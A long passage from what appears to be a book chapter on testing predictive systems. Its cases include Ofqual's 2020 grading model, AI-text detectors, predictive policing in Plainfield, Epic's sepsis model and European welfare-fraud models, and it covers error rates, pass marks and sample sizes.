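Ofqual decided to adjust the grades with a statistical model, a fixed procedure with no machine learning in it. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, describes the steps. For each A-level subject at each school, the model started from the grades that students there had earned over the previous three years. It raised or lowered these if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the model allotted a class of 20 two As, the student ranked third got a B, however good that student was. In subjects where a school had few students, the model gave more weight to the teachers' own grades, which tended to be generous, so class size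 could affect a student's result.

Ofqual tested and compared 11 candidate models by using earlier data to predict grades for 2019, when students had sat real exams. The chosen model put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. Ofqual also checked whether the predictions were less accurate for schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and found very small effects.

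The weak point of the test was the ranking. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. This gave the model a perfect ranking, which teachers could not supply in 2020. Ofqual acknowledges in its interim report that the accuracy figures assume correct rankings. On that assumption, the model was about as likely to give a student the right grade as ordinary exam marking is to match a senior examiner's judgement. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but nobody could check the assumption.

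Ofqual also could not establish what a particular student would have achieved. It considered predicting each student's grade from their earlier results but rejected the idea as too unreliable. One type of model it tried, which used earlier results and school performance, explained only about 55 percent of the variation in A-level biology marks. Ofqual instead predicted results for a whole school and left the rest to teachers, but each student still received an individual grade. The *Executive summary* says "we will never know" whether students who believed they would have done better in the exam were right.

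The model did keep national results steady. In a letter to Parliament on 6 August, Ofqual (2020) forecast an average rise of about 2 percent at A level and 1 percent at GCSE. The actual share of A-level grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

Keeping results steady meant lowering a lot of teachers' grades. Ofqual reported that 96.4 percent of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it, but "within one grade" includes a student who needs a B for a university place and gets a C. Teachers put 65 percent of grades at B or above. If the final share was about two points up on 2019, at roughly 53 percent, then at least 12 grades in every 100 must have dropped from B or above to C or below. The total number lowered would be higher, because this counts only one grade boundary.

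In August 2020, shortly after the A-level results came out, the authorities stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This protected students whom the model had marked down, but it gave up the steady national results that the model had been designed to deliver. Ofqual had been trying to protect both comparable standards from year to year and a fair grade for each student. It could measure how well the model maintained the national standard, but a student who lost a university place had reason to care only about their own grade.

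### When no usable measure exists

Ofqual had little choice but to grade students whose results it couldn't observe. Most developers can wait, collect better data or drop the project, but they often go ahead anyway.

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten research articles from 2023 and 2024, each presenting a tool that reads free text in patients' records to help clinicians make decisions. For each tool, they compared what it predicted with what it would have to predict to meet its stated medical goal. The two did not match for three of the tools.

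One tool was supposed to find depression that doctors were missing in people with cancer. Its developers trained it on recorded diagnoses, so the patients it was meant to find, whose depression nobody had noticed, were labelled as not depressed. Another tool was supposed to choose the best treatment for back pain, but it was trained on which treatments patients had been sent for, with no record of whether they got better. A third was supposed to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria, but it was trained on past decisions that had not always followed them.

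The developers discussed these problems in their articles, but none of them stopped. Suitable data were unavailable or would have taken too much time and money to create, so the developers pursued goals that the existing data could support, such as saving staff time or finding out whether an extra source of data improved predictions.

This is defensible as research, since other teams can learn from a prototype that falls short. It becomes dangerous when the description omits the limitation. The abstract of the back-pain article refers to "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", which the tool couldn't do. A hospital manager who read only the abstract might well buy it for that purpose. Saving time may also depend on quality, because a doctor who has to recheck every referral saves very little.

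Kernahan and colleagues chose a small, specialised set of articles, so three in ten is not an estimate of how many hospital tools have the wrong target. They also did not declare the other seven valid, because they could judge only from what the developers disclosed, and a team that hadn't noticed a problem would not have mentioned it.

Some teams do stop when they cannot measure what they want to predict. Chappidi and Singh found two projects abandoned for this reason. One was the project mentioned earlier to identify high-risk labour operations, in which a practitioner suggested using reports of illegal fishing. The team dropped it while still working out how to turn that aim into something a model could predict. The practitioner thought they might return to it if they had a close partnership with frontline organisations, which could presumably tell them what was happening on the ground.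 The other was an algorithm to predict criminality, which its developers abandoned only after building it. The labour project had used far fewer resources by the time it ran into the problem.

A team without a usable measure can sometimes create one for a small sample. The developers of the depression tool could have interviewed a few hundred cancer patients and checked how many of the depressed ones it missed. This would cost much less than relabelling every record, and would provide enough data to test the tool, even if not enough to train it. Otherwise, the team can make a narrower claim. It could accurately say that the tool "predicts which patients will receive a diagnosis of depression", and a hospital could decide whether that is useful. If nobody can test the only claim that would be useful, the team should stop working on the tool.

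### Whether to base the decision on a prediction

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen targets. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Developers usually justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the systems tend to fail by those same standards, for reasons that better engineering won't easily fix.

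One reason is that a prediction doesn't tell anybody what to do. A court may learn that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing, but not whether detention or a text-message reminder is the better response. Another is that the recorded target can differ from the real goal, as with costs and illness. Wang and colleagues add that people and circumstances change after the training data are collected, that some life events are hard to predict with any amount of data, and that errors can fall more heavily on some groups. People may also change their behaviour to suit the score, and can find a score very hard to contest. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, rather than leaving critics to prove that it is.

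The health algorithm partly supports them. Choosing patients for the programme meant judging what it would do for each of them, and the developers predicted future bills instead. But changing the prediction target removed 84 percent of the measured bias, which counts against the idea that such faults are hard to fix by engineering. The objection about contesting a score seems harder to answer, because students whom the 2020 model marked down had no exam paper to submit for a second marking.

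A common reply, also made for early release, is that people make errors too, so the people who would otherwise decide should face the same test. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this test on doctors, who had the final say over most patients. The programme enrolled 1.3 percent of their sample, and the researchers compared these patients with the groups that other methods would have chosen.

| How the programme's patients are chosen | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
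|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, mostly by doctors | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar cost scores | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Sickest, by prediction, among patients with similar cost scores | 6.4% | 26.9% |
| Sickest, by prediction, among all patients | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Among patients with similar scores, the doctors were no better than random selection at finding those with the most chronic illnesses. A model with the right target would have found about twice as many of the illnesses. The comparison is not entirely fair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors such as where patients lived and which practice they attended, and doctors might reasonably prefer patients who were keen to take part. Still, the result suggests that replacing the algorithm with doctors' judgement would not have solved the problem.

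Ofqual had pointed out that it had no data to check the accuracy of methods that relied more on teachers' grades. So when the model's exam grades were withdrawn, many students received grades from a process that had been tested less than the model.

The reply has limits, though. If predicting chronic illnesses is the wrong target, it matters little that a model does it better than a doctor. A faulty target in a widely sold product also affects patients across the country in the same way, while a doctor with poor judgement affects one practice. But the manufacturer can correct the target everywhere at once, which nobody can do with doctors.

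A hospital could also use a simple rule instead of a model or a person's judgement. It could offer places to everyone whose blood tests show badly controlled diabetes, and hold a lottery if too many qualify. This rule would miss some very ill people, including those who never had the test. But patients could understand it, check whether the hospital had applied it correctly, and complain if it hadn't. A predictive model should have to do better than both this rule and the doctors.

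## Choosing the error rates and setting the pass mark

A system that sorts people or documents can miss a case it should find, or flag one it shouldn't. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. An organisation therefore has to decide what rate of each it can accept, and use that decision to set a pass mark that the system must reach before release.

### Three rates

Testers describe these mistakes with three rates:

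- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, or real cases flagged ÷ all real cases.
- The false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake, or other cases flagged ÷ all other cases.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, or real cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged.

As in the earlier example about Amsterdam's welfare files, positive predictive value falls with the base rate even if the other two rates stay the same. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then:

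positive predictive value = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Vendors tend to advertise sensitivity and false positive rates, but a person the system flags has more reason to care about positive predictive value. A student accused of handing in an AI-written essay wants to know how often such accusations are right.

### OpenAI's text detector

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company reported that the tool caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text.

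Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through it, of which AI wrote 100. The detector flags 26 of those 100, along with 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. That makes 107 flags, of which about 24 percent are right, so roughly three out of four accused students are innocent. The result would look much better at a school where half the essays came from AI:

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
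|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 86 | 13% |
| 100 | 26 | 81 | 24% |
| 300 | 78 | 63 | 55% |
| 500 | 130 | 45 | 74% |

An unflagged essay was also only slightly less likely to be AI-written. In the example with 100 AI-written essays, the detector leaves 893 essays unflagged, and AI wrote 74 of them. That is 8 percent, compared with 10 percent of all the essays.

According to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*, OpenAI had given the 26 percent figure from the start. It also warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, worked significantly worse in languages other than English, and shouldn't be the main basis for a decision. Fortune (2023) quoted Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, as saying the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes". OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023 because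 of its "low rate of accuracy".

The announcement named no result that would have stopped the release. OpenAI said it was making the detector public "to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". The figures came from what it called a "challenge set", so the detector may have done better on ordinary essays. But OpenAI could have answered much of the question about usefulness with simple arithmetic, and a few volunteer schools could have tried the detector on essays whose authors they already knew. Releasing it to everyone let teachers try it on students who could be harmed by a wrong result.

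### How detectors perform now

Detectors have improved greatly since then. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on more than 36,000 documents, including news, fiction and student essays. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97 percent, with one false flag. At these rates, the school with 100 AI-written essays would catch 97 of them and would probably accuse nobody wrongly.

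The results are less reassuring when people use AI to edit their own writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested an earlier version of Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before AI could have written them. The researchers then had an AI model improve the prose of each. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the improved versions and GPTZero 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 percent.

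Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the school's rules, so a school has to decide what counts as AI-written before it can calculate an error rate. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the school's 1,000 essays and polished another 200, and the school allows polishing. The version of Pangram that Karr and colleagues tested would catch about 97 of the 100, since it missed under 3 percent of the abstracts that AI wrote from scratch. It would also flag about 129 of the 200 polished essays. Only 43 percent of its flags would then be right, even though it flagged no essays that students wrote unaided. The AI model in the study rewrote sentences rather than just correcting grammar, so lighter help might set off fewer flags.

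Sensitivity also drops when people try to avoid detection. Karr and colleagues put the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through Undetectable AI, a tool that disguises AI text, and both detectors then missed more than 96 percent of them. Jabarian and Imas's earlier *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram held up well against a different disguising tool, StealthGPT, so results against one such tool do little to predict results against another.

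A low false positive rate in English also does not carry over to every language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free public detectors on Kazakh text and found that one flagged 81.4 percent of the human-written passages.

Documents written before ChatGPT's release offer an easy way to measure false positives, because ChatGPT can't have written them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on application essays from before the release and found very few false flags. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts were also counted. The study could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because there was no way to know which recent applicants had used AI.

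### Crime predictions in Plainfield

The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought software from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, to predict where and when crimes would happen. Reporters at The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, later compared 23,631 of the software's predictions with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023).

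*How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) counted a prediction as a match only if a crime of the predicted type happened in the predicted place during the predicted police shift, which lasted over 11 hours. Geolitica's boxes on the map were about 500 feet on each side, but the reporters used 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses. They left out the 129 predictions where a police car had visited the box, because officers might have scared off a criminal and made a good prediction look wrong. Including those predictions barely changed the result.

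Robbery and aggravated assault, which the software grouped together, had a slightly higher success rate, with 32 correct predictions out of 5,722. At that rate, a department would have to visit about 179 boxes for each correct one. If each visit lasted 20 minutes, roughly the average in Plainfield's records, that would take about 60 hours of patrolling. Even in the correct box, the officer would be there for only 20 minutes of a long shift and would probably miss the crime.

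The half-percent figure is a little unfair to the software, though, which made 80 predictions a day when people reported only 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. If exactly one prediction had matched each of those crimes, only 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been right. Sensitivity, the share of crimes that the software predicted, could have reached 100 percent, but it predicted only 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 percent.

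Many victims never go to the police, so some predictions may have matched unreported crimes. Even if counting those crimes doubled the number of matches, fewer than one prediction in 100 would have been right. Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's questions.

Police captain David Guarino told the reporters, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," and said this was why the department got rid of the software. Officials said that any patrol in a predicted box was a coincidence. The contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Guarino thought the money could have gone to a youth mentoring programme.

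The department could have run this check itself. It received the predictions every day and already kept the crime reports, so after a month or two it could have counted how many predictions matched reported crimes. It could also have compared the software with a simpler method, such as sending patrols to the blocks with the most crime the year before. The police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which also used and dropped the software, wrote that many officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

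### What 80 percent accuracy means

*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine, a health system based in Omaha, ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy peaked near 80 percent. A cancer registry is a database of patients' cancers, which staff compile from medical records. Nebraska Medicine does use AI for other jobs, such as staffing and scheduling, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy* describes 22 tools that it had developed in-house and put to use. It stopped the registry tool at the pilot stage, whereas OpenAI released its detector on the public web and published the poor figures with it.

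Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a bad basis for comparing detectors. OpenAI's detector would have been right about 845 of the school's 1,000 essays, or 84.5 percent, including 819 human-written essays it didn't flag. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 90 percent. Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, so when the cases a system is meant to find are rare, it can score well without finding any.

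For a registry, it also matters whether the 80 percent refers to single items or whole entries. Suppose each patient's entry has ten items, such as tumour type and date of diagnosis, and a tool gets each item right 80 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, only about 11 percent of entries will be completely right, and staff will have to check nearly all of them. If instead 80 percent of whole entries are right, and the tool can flag the doubtful ones, it could save staff a lot of reading.

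A more useful pass mark would set a limit on the errors left after staff check the entries, and require a minimum saving in staff time. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws lessons from language tools at British Columbia's cancer registry, similarly recommends defining a project by its business objectives rather than by technical accuracy alone.

### Turning costs into a pass mark

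Someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a university decides that it takes 20 correctly caught AI-written essays to offset the harm of one false accusation. The detector is then worth using only if it makes more than 20 right flags for every wrong one. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right, must therefore be above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent. In general, if a wrong flag does k times as much harm as a right flag does good, the positive predictive value must be above k ÷ (k + 1).

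The university can use this to calculate the highest false positive rate it can accept. If AI wrote 10 percent of the essays, a detector that catches 26 percent of those would need a false positive rate below 0.14 percent. The rate for OpenAI's detector was about 60 times that. A detector that catches 97 percent could have a false positive rate of up to 0.54 percent, because its additional correct flags would offset more wrong ones. For a sepsis warning, k might be well below 1, since a missed case can kill a patient and a false alarm may take up only a few minutes of a nurse's time.

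No statistical method can supply k. The university benefits from catching cheats, while the student suffers from a false accusation, so the office that runs the detector shouldn't choose k alone.

Passing this test isn't enough if the existing process does better. Suppose teachers reading 1,000 essays without software catch 40 of the AI-written ones and wrongly accuse one student. With software, they catch 70 and wrongly accuse three. They catch 30 more cheats but make two more false accusations, so the software is an improvement only if a false accusation is less than 15 times as bad as a missed cheat. A university that had decided it was 20 times as bad should not use the software.

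Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score reaches a cut-off, which the user can adjust. Raising the cut-off reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas recommend starting with a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate the institution will tolerate. The institution then sets each detector's cut-off to stay under the cap and picks the detector that misses the least AI text. In their 2025 test of four detectors, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 percent and still caught AI text reliably. RoBERTa, a free detector, wrongly flagged 95 percent of human passages at a cut-off score of 0.5.

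A common alternative is to choose the cut-off that gives the biggest gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate. This gives the two rates equal weight, which implies a judgement about how bad a missed cheat is compared with a false accusation. If AI wrote 10 percent of the essays, there are nine human-written essays for every AI-written one, so a one-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate affects nine times as many essays as the same rise in sensitivity. Equal weighting then treats a missed cheat as nine times as bad as a false accusation, which few universities would agree to if asked directly.

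A cap on the false positive rate is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that most flags are right. If AI wrote only 5 essays in 1,000, a detector with 97 percent sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent would flag about ten essays, and about half of those flags would be wrong. An institution that expects few real cases needs a lower cap.

### Fixing the pass mark before seeing the results

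Once people have seen a result, they can usually find a standard that it meets. Someone who wanted to keep OpenAI's detector could have correctly pointed out that it was almost three times as likely to flag an AI-written text as a human-written one, but this would not have helped the 81 students.

The definition of success needs to be set before the test, along with the pass mark. When The Markup counted a reported crime of any type in the right place and shift as a match, 18 percent of Plainfield's predictions had one. That is more than 40 times the share under the original definition, from the same predictions and crime reports, so a vendor who could choose the definition afterwards would have good reason to choose the looser one. Geolitica's website also quoted a Plainfield sergeant describing a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot. With 80 predictions a day for months, a few hits like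 that were likely even if the software was nearly useless.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad system will pass. Suppose a bad system has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developers test 20 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. They should choose the best version using one set of cases, then test it once on a set they have not used.

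The cut-off also has to be fixed in advance. Jabarian and Imas calculated each detector's ideal cut-off from the same passages they used to measure its errors, to show each one at its best. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. This method is reasonable for comparing products, but a school that has to choose its cut-off before seeing the essays should expect somewhat worse results.

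Sticking to a pass mark can mean rejecting a system that narrowly misses it but may be good enough. The organisation can still change its mind if it records the original mark, the result and the reason for the change. Others can then judge whether the reason would have seemed convincing before the test.

### How many cases a test needs

A system can get a perfect result on a small test and still have a serious error rate. If it fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence. When p is small, this rate is very close to 3/n.

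Three tests of Pangram found no false positives, but they don't provide equally strong evidence:

| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate could be as high as | False flags per 100,000 human texts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 0.98% | 980 |
| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% | 151 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% | 31 |

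The three tests used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text, so the rows can't simply be added together. Jabarian and Imas also report that Pangram performed well under a cap of 0.01 percent, or one false flag in 10,000. Their 1,992 human passages were too few to show that it met that cap, because a detector with a false-flag rate 15 times the cap could have produced the same result.

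The same rule gives the size of test needed. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.5 percent takes about 600 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The failure must be possible in every case counted. An AI-text detector can produce a false positive only on human-written text, and a diagnostic system can miss a disease only in a patient who has it. If 5 percent of patients have a disease, a hospital needs records on about 6,000 patients to get 300 who have it, and even if the system catches all 300, it could still be missing 1 percent of cases.

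If one of n trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so meeting the same 0.5 percent limit takes around 950 cases instead of 600. Testers should decide beforehand how many cases to run and how many failures to allow. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks good.

Requiring a perfect score on a small test can also easily fail good systems. If the limit is 0.5 percent, a detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.1 percent is well within it, but has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 600 human texts without a mistake. A better test would use 3,000 texts and allow up to eight mistakes. A detector right at the 0.5 percent limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing, while the one at 0.1 percent would pass more than 99 percent of the time. The larger test protects the public just as well and is much less likely to reject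 a useful detector.

This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and that the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet later, and neither assumption is safe. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set detectors to flag 1 percent of human text in standard test collections, then ran them on real web pages and found a higher rate of false flags. Its method overstates the rate somewhat, but the false flags also clustered on particular websites, apparently because the page templates set them off. A tester would learn little more from a thousand pages of one such site than from a handful, and might never find the problem in 10,000 pages from other sites.

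## Testing on the people and places where the system will be used

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the same sepsis warning software from Epic, the records vendor, and researchers have tested it at many of them. The results vary so much that no hospital can safely assume the software will work as well for its patients as it did elsewhere.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It combines facts from a patient's record, including age, laboratory results and medication, into a score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff if the score reaches a cut-off. Researchers often measure how well such a score works by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three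 sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. They used ten months of records from 2018 and 2019, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis, compared with almost 7 percent if patients had been flagged at random.

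According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, Epic objected that the researchers had set the cut-off too low, which produced many false alarms. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught more patients, and the model was already missing two-thirds of the patients it was meant to catch.

A better defence of Epic is that the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. They used criteria from two US government health agencies, while Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may therefore come from counting different patients as having sepsis.

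The model also performed poorly at hospitals outside Michigan. The systematic review combined three outside studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and got an AUROC of 0.65. It also calculated that 99.7 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, though with samples this large, even small differences would produce a high figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would be especially useful at these hospitals.

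### Warnings that come after the doctor has acted

A model can also appear to predict an illness when it is picking up what doctors have done about it. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics at 10:00, the patient's score might jump at 10:15, and the patient might meet the formal definition of sepsis at 1:00. A test that compared the score with the time the patient met the definition would credit the model with a warning almost three hours early, though the doctor would have learned nothing from it.

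Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked separately at the predictions a sepsis model made before treatment began. When they used only data from before patients had received treatments or medical tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

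Results from a model that relies on doctors' orders may not transfer well between hospitals, because the model's accuracy depends on how quickly staff order tests and enter them in the record. A hospital with slow or incomplete records may get much less from the model than one where nurses draw blood on arrival, even if the two hospitals' patients are equally ill.

### When the patients change

The mix of patients at a single hospital can also change over time. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* describes a study of 24 hospitals at the start of the pandemic. In the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent while patient numbers fell by 35 percent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after staff complained that there were too many,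 a year before the results of its test came out.

The doubling does not prove that the model had become worse at telling which patients had sepsis. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the researchers thought this could explain why a larger share set off alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. The link between symptoms and sepsis may also have changed. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 might well have been caused by COVID-19 in April 2020.

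Researchers call it dataset shift, or data shift, when a model performs worse because its cases have changed. The remedy depends on what changed. If patients are sicker but their symptoms mean the same as before, a new cut-off may be enough. If a fever no longer points to the same illness, someone has to retrain the model or stop using it.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released an overhauled version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. To make the results comparable, they set the cut-off at each health system so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

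| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged by mistake | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a flag was more likely to be right in Oregon, because sepsis was over three times as common there. If the model had had Oregon's error rates on MetroHealth's patients, only about 8 percent of its flags would have been right. The cut-offs also differ too much between sites for one site to copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer.

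The 60 percent figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, who made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from that hour if the results of a standard blood count weren't yet available, because those scores were unreliable. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all cases at Michigan. There was little time to warn anyone about these patients, so it would be harsh to count them all as failures of the model, but a hospital still needs another way to find them.

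Even so, the new version beat the old one at all four places and at every cut-off. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before those orders. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health-care organisations still used the old one.

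False alarms remained a problem, and staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The study does not show whether fewer patients died. The hospitals were already acting on the new model's alerts, so doctors may have ordered more tests in response, which would have made the alerts look more accurate. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both models without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals relied on them for patient care. A hospital buying its first sepsis model does not yet rely on such alerts, so it can record the scores for a few months before anyone sees them.

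### Why one figure is not enough

An average for a whole hospital or city can hide a system's poor performance for one group. If a model detects a disease in 90 percent of 900 white patients who have it and 50 percent of 100 Black patients who have it, its overall sensitivity is 86 percent. To find the problem, testers have to calculate the error rates for each group separately, which is known as subgroup testing.

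Wong and colleagues tested the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for whom it performed much better or worse than expected from that group's sepsis rate.

The tester also has to decide which rate should be equal across groups. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 welfare recipients, 20 percent of payments are wrong in the first and 5 percent in the second. In both groups, a model catches 80 percent of the wrong payments and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the correct ones.

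| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Correct payments flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 33% | 70% |

Someone whose payments are correct faces the same risk of being flagged in either group, but investigating a flagged person is much more likely to find nothing wrong in the second group. As Lighthouse Reports points out, correcting one kind of imbalance tends to worsen another when the groups' true rates of incorrect payments differ. I would give priority to the risk for people who have done nothing wrong, since they gain nothing from being investigated. A city should make that choice openly and before it sees the results.

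### Rotterdam's and France's welfare models

Rotterdam had a script for part of this testing but didn't run it, so reporters tested the model after the city had stopped using it. With the code and training data, they could change one fact about a recipient at a time and see how the risk score changed. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), they found that a mother who was not Dutch and was short of money had one of the highest-risk profiles, and that being young and speaking little Dutch raised the score further.

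The training data may explain some of this, because honest mistakes were labelled as fraud. People who read Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on forms, so the model could have learned to treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud.

The reporters' tests show how the model treated different people, but not how often it was wrong about them. To measure that, Rotterdam would have had to investigate a random sample of recipients, including people with low scores. Among people whose payments were correct, it could then have compared the share of each group that the model had flagged. Random investigations burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, but a few hundred, done once, would have been a small addition to the 1,000 that the city carried out every year.

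van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have found the bias before launch by examining the model's inputs, which included neighbourhood, enrolment in language courses and partner history. This is a cheap check and worth doing, but it can't show how large an effect an input has. It can also miss bias altogether, as Amsterdam found when a model that used neither nationality nor ethnic background wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

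Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, though sources disagree about the date. The city says it paused the model in mid-2021 because of bias it could not remove. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website where visitors can try the model, also gives 2021 as the end date, and a table in the chapter by van Schie and colleagues lists the model as in service from 2018 to 2021. The chapter's abstract, however, gives 2023 as the date and the reporters' investigation as the reason. The reporters published their findings in March 2023, after the model was already out of use, so their article can't have been the reason.

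When Lighthouse asked, CNAF, the French benefits agency, had never audited its model for bias. Lighthouse has investigated welfare fraud systems in five European countries and reports finding evidence of discrimination against vulnerable groups, so there was good reason to look. An inexpensive first step would have been to use the scores CNAF already had to count how many people in each group were above the cut-off. If the difference was large, the agency would have known where to check whether the flags were right, though the difference alone would not have proved that the model was unfair.

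### Facial recognition in Essex

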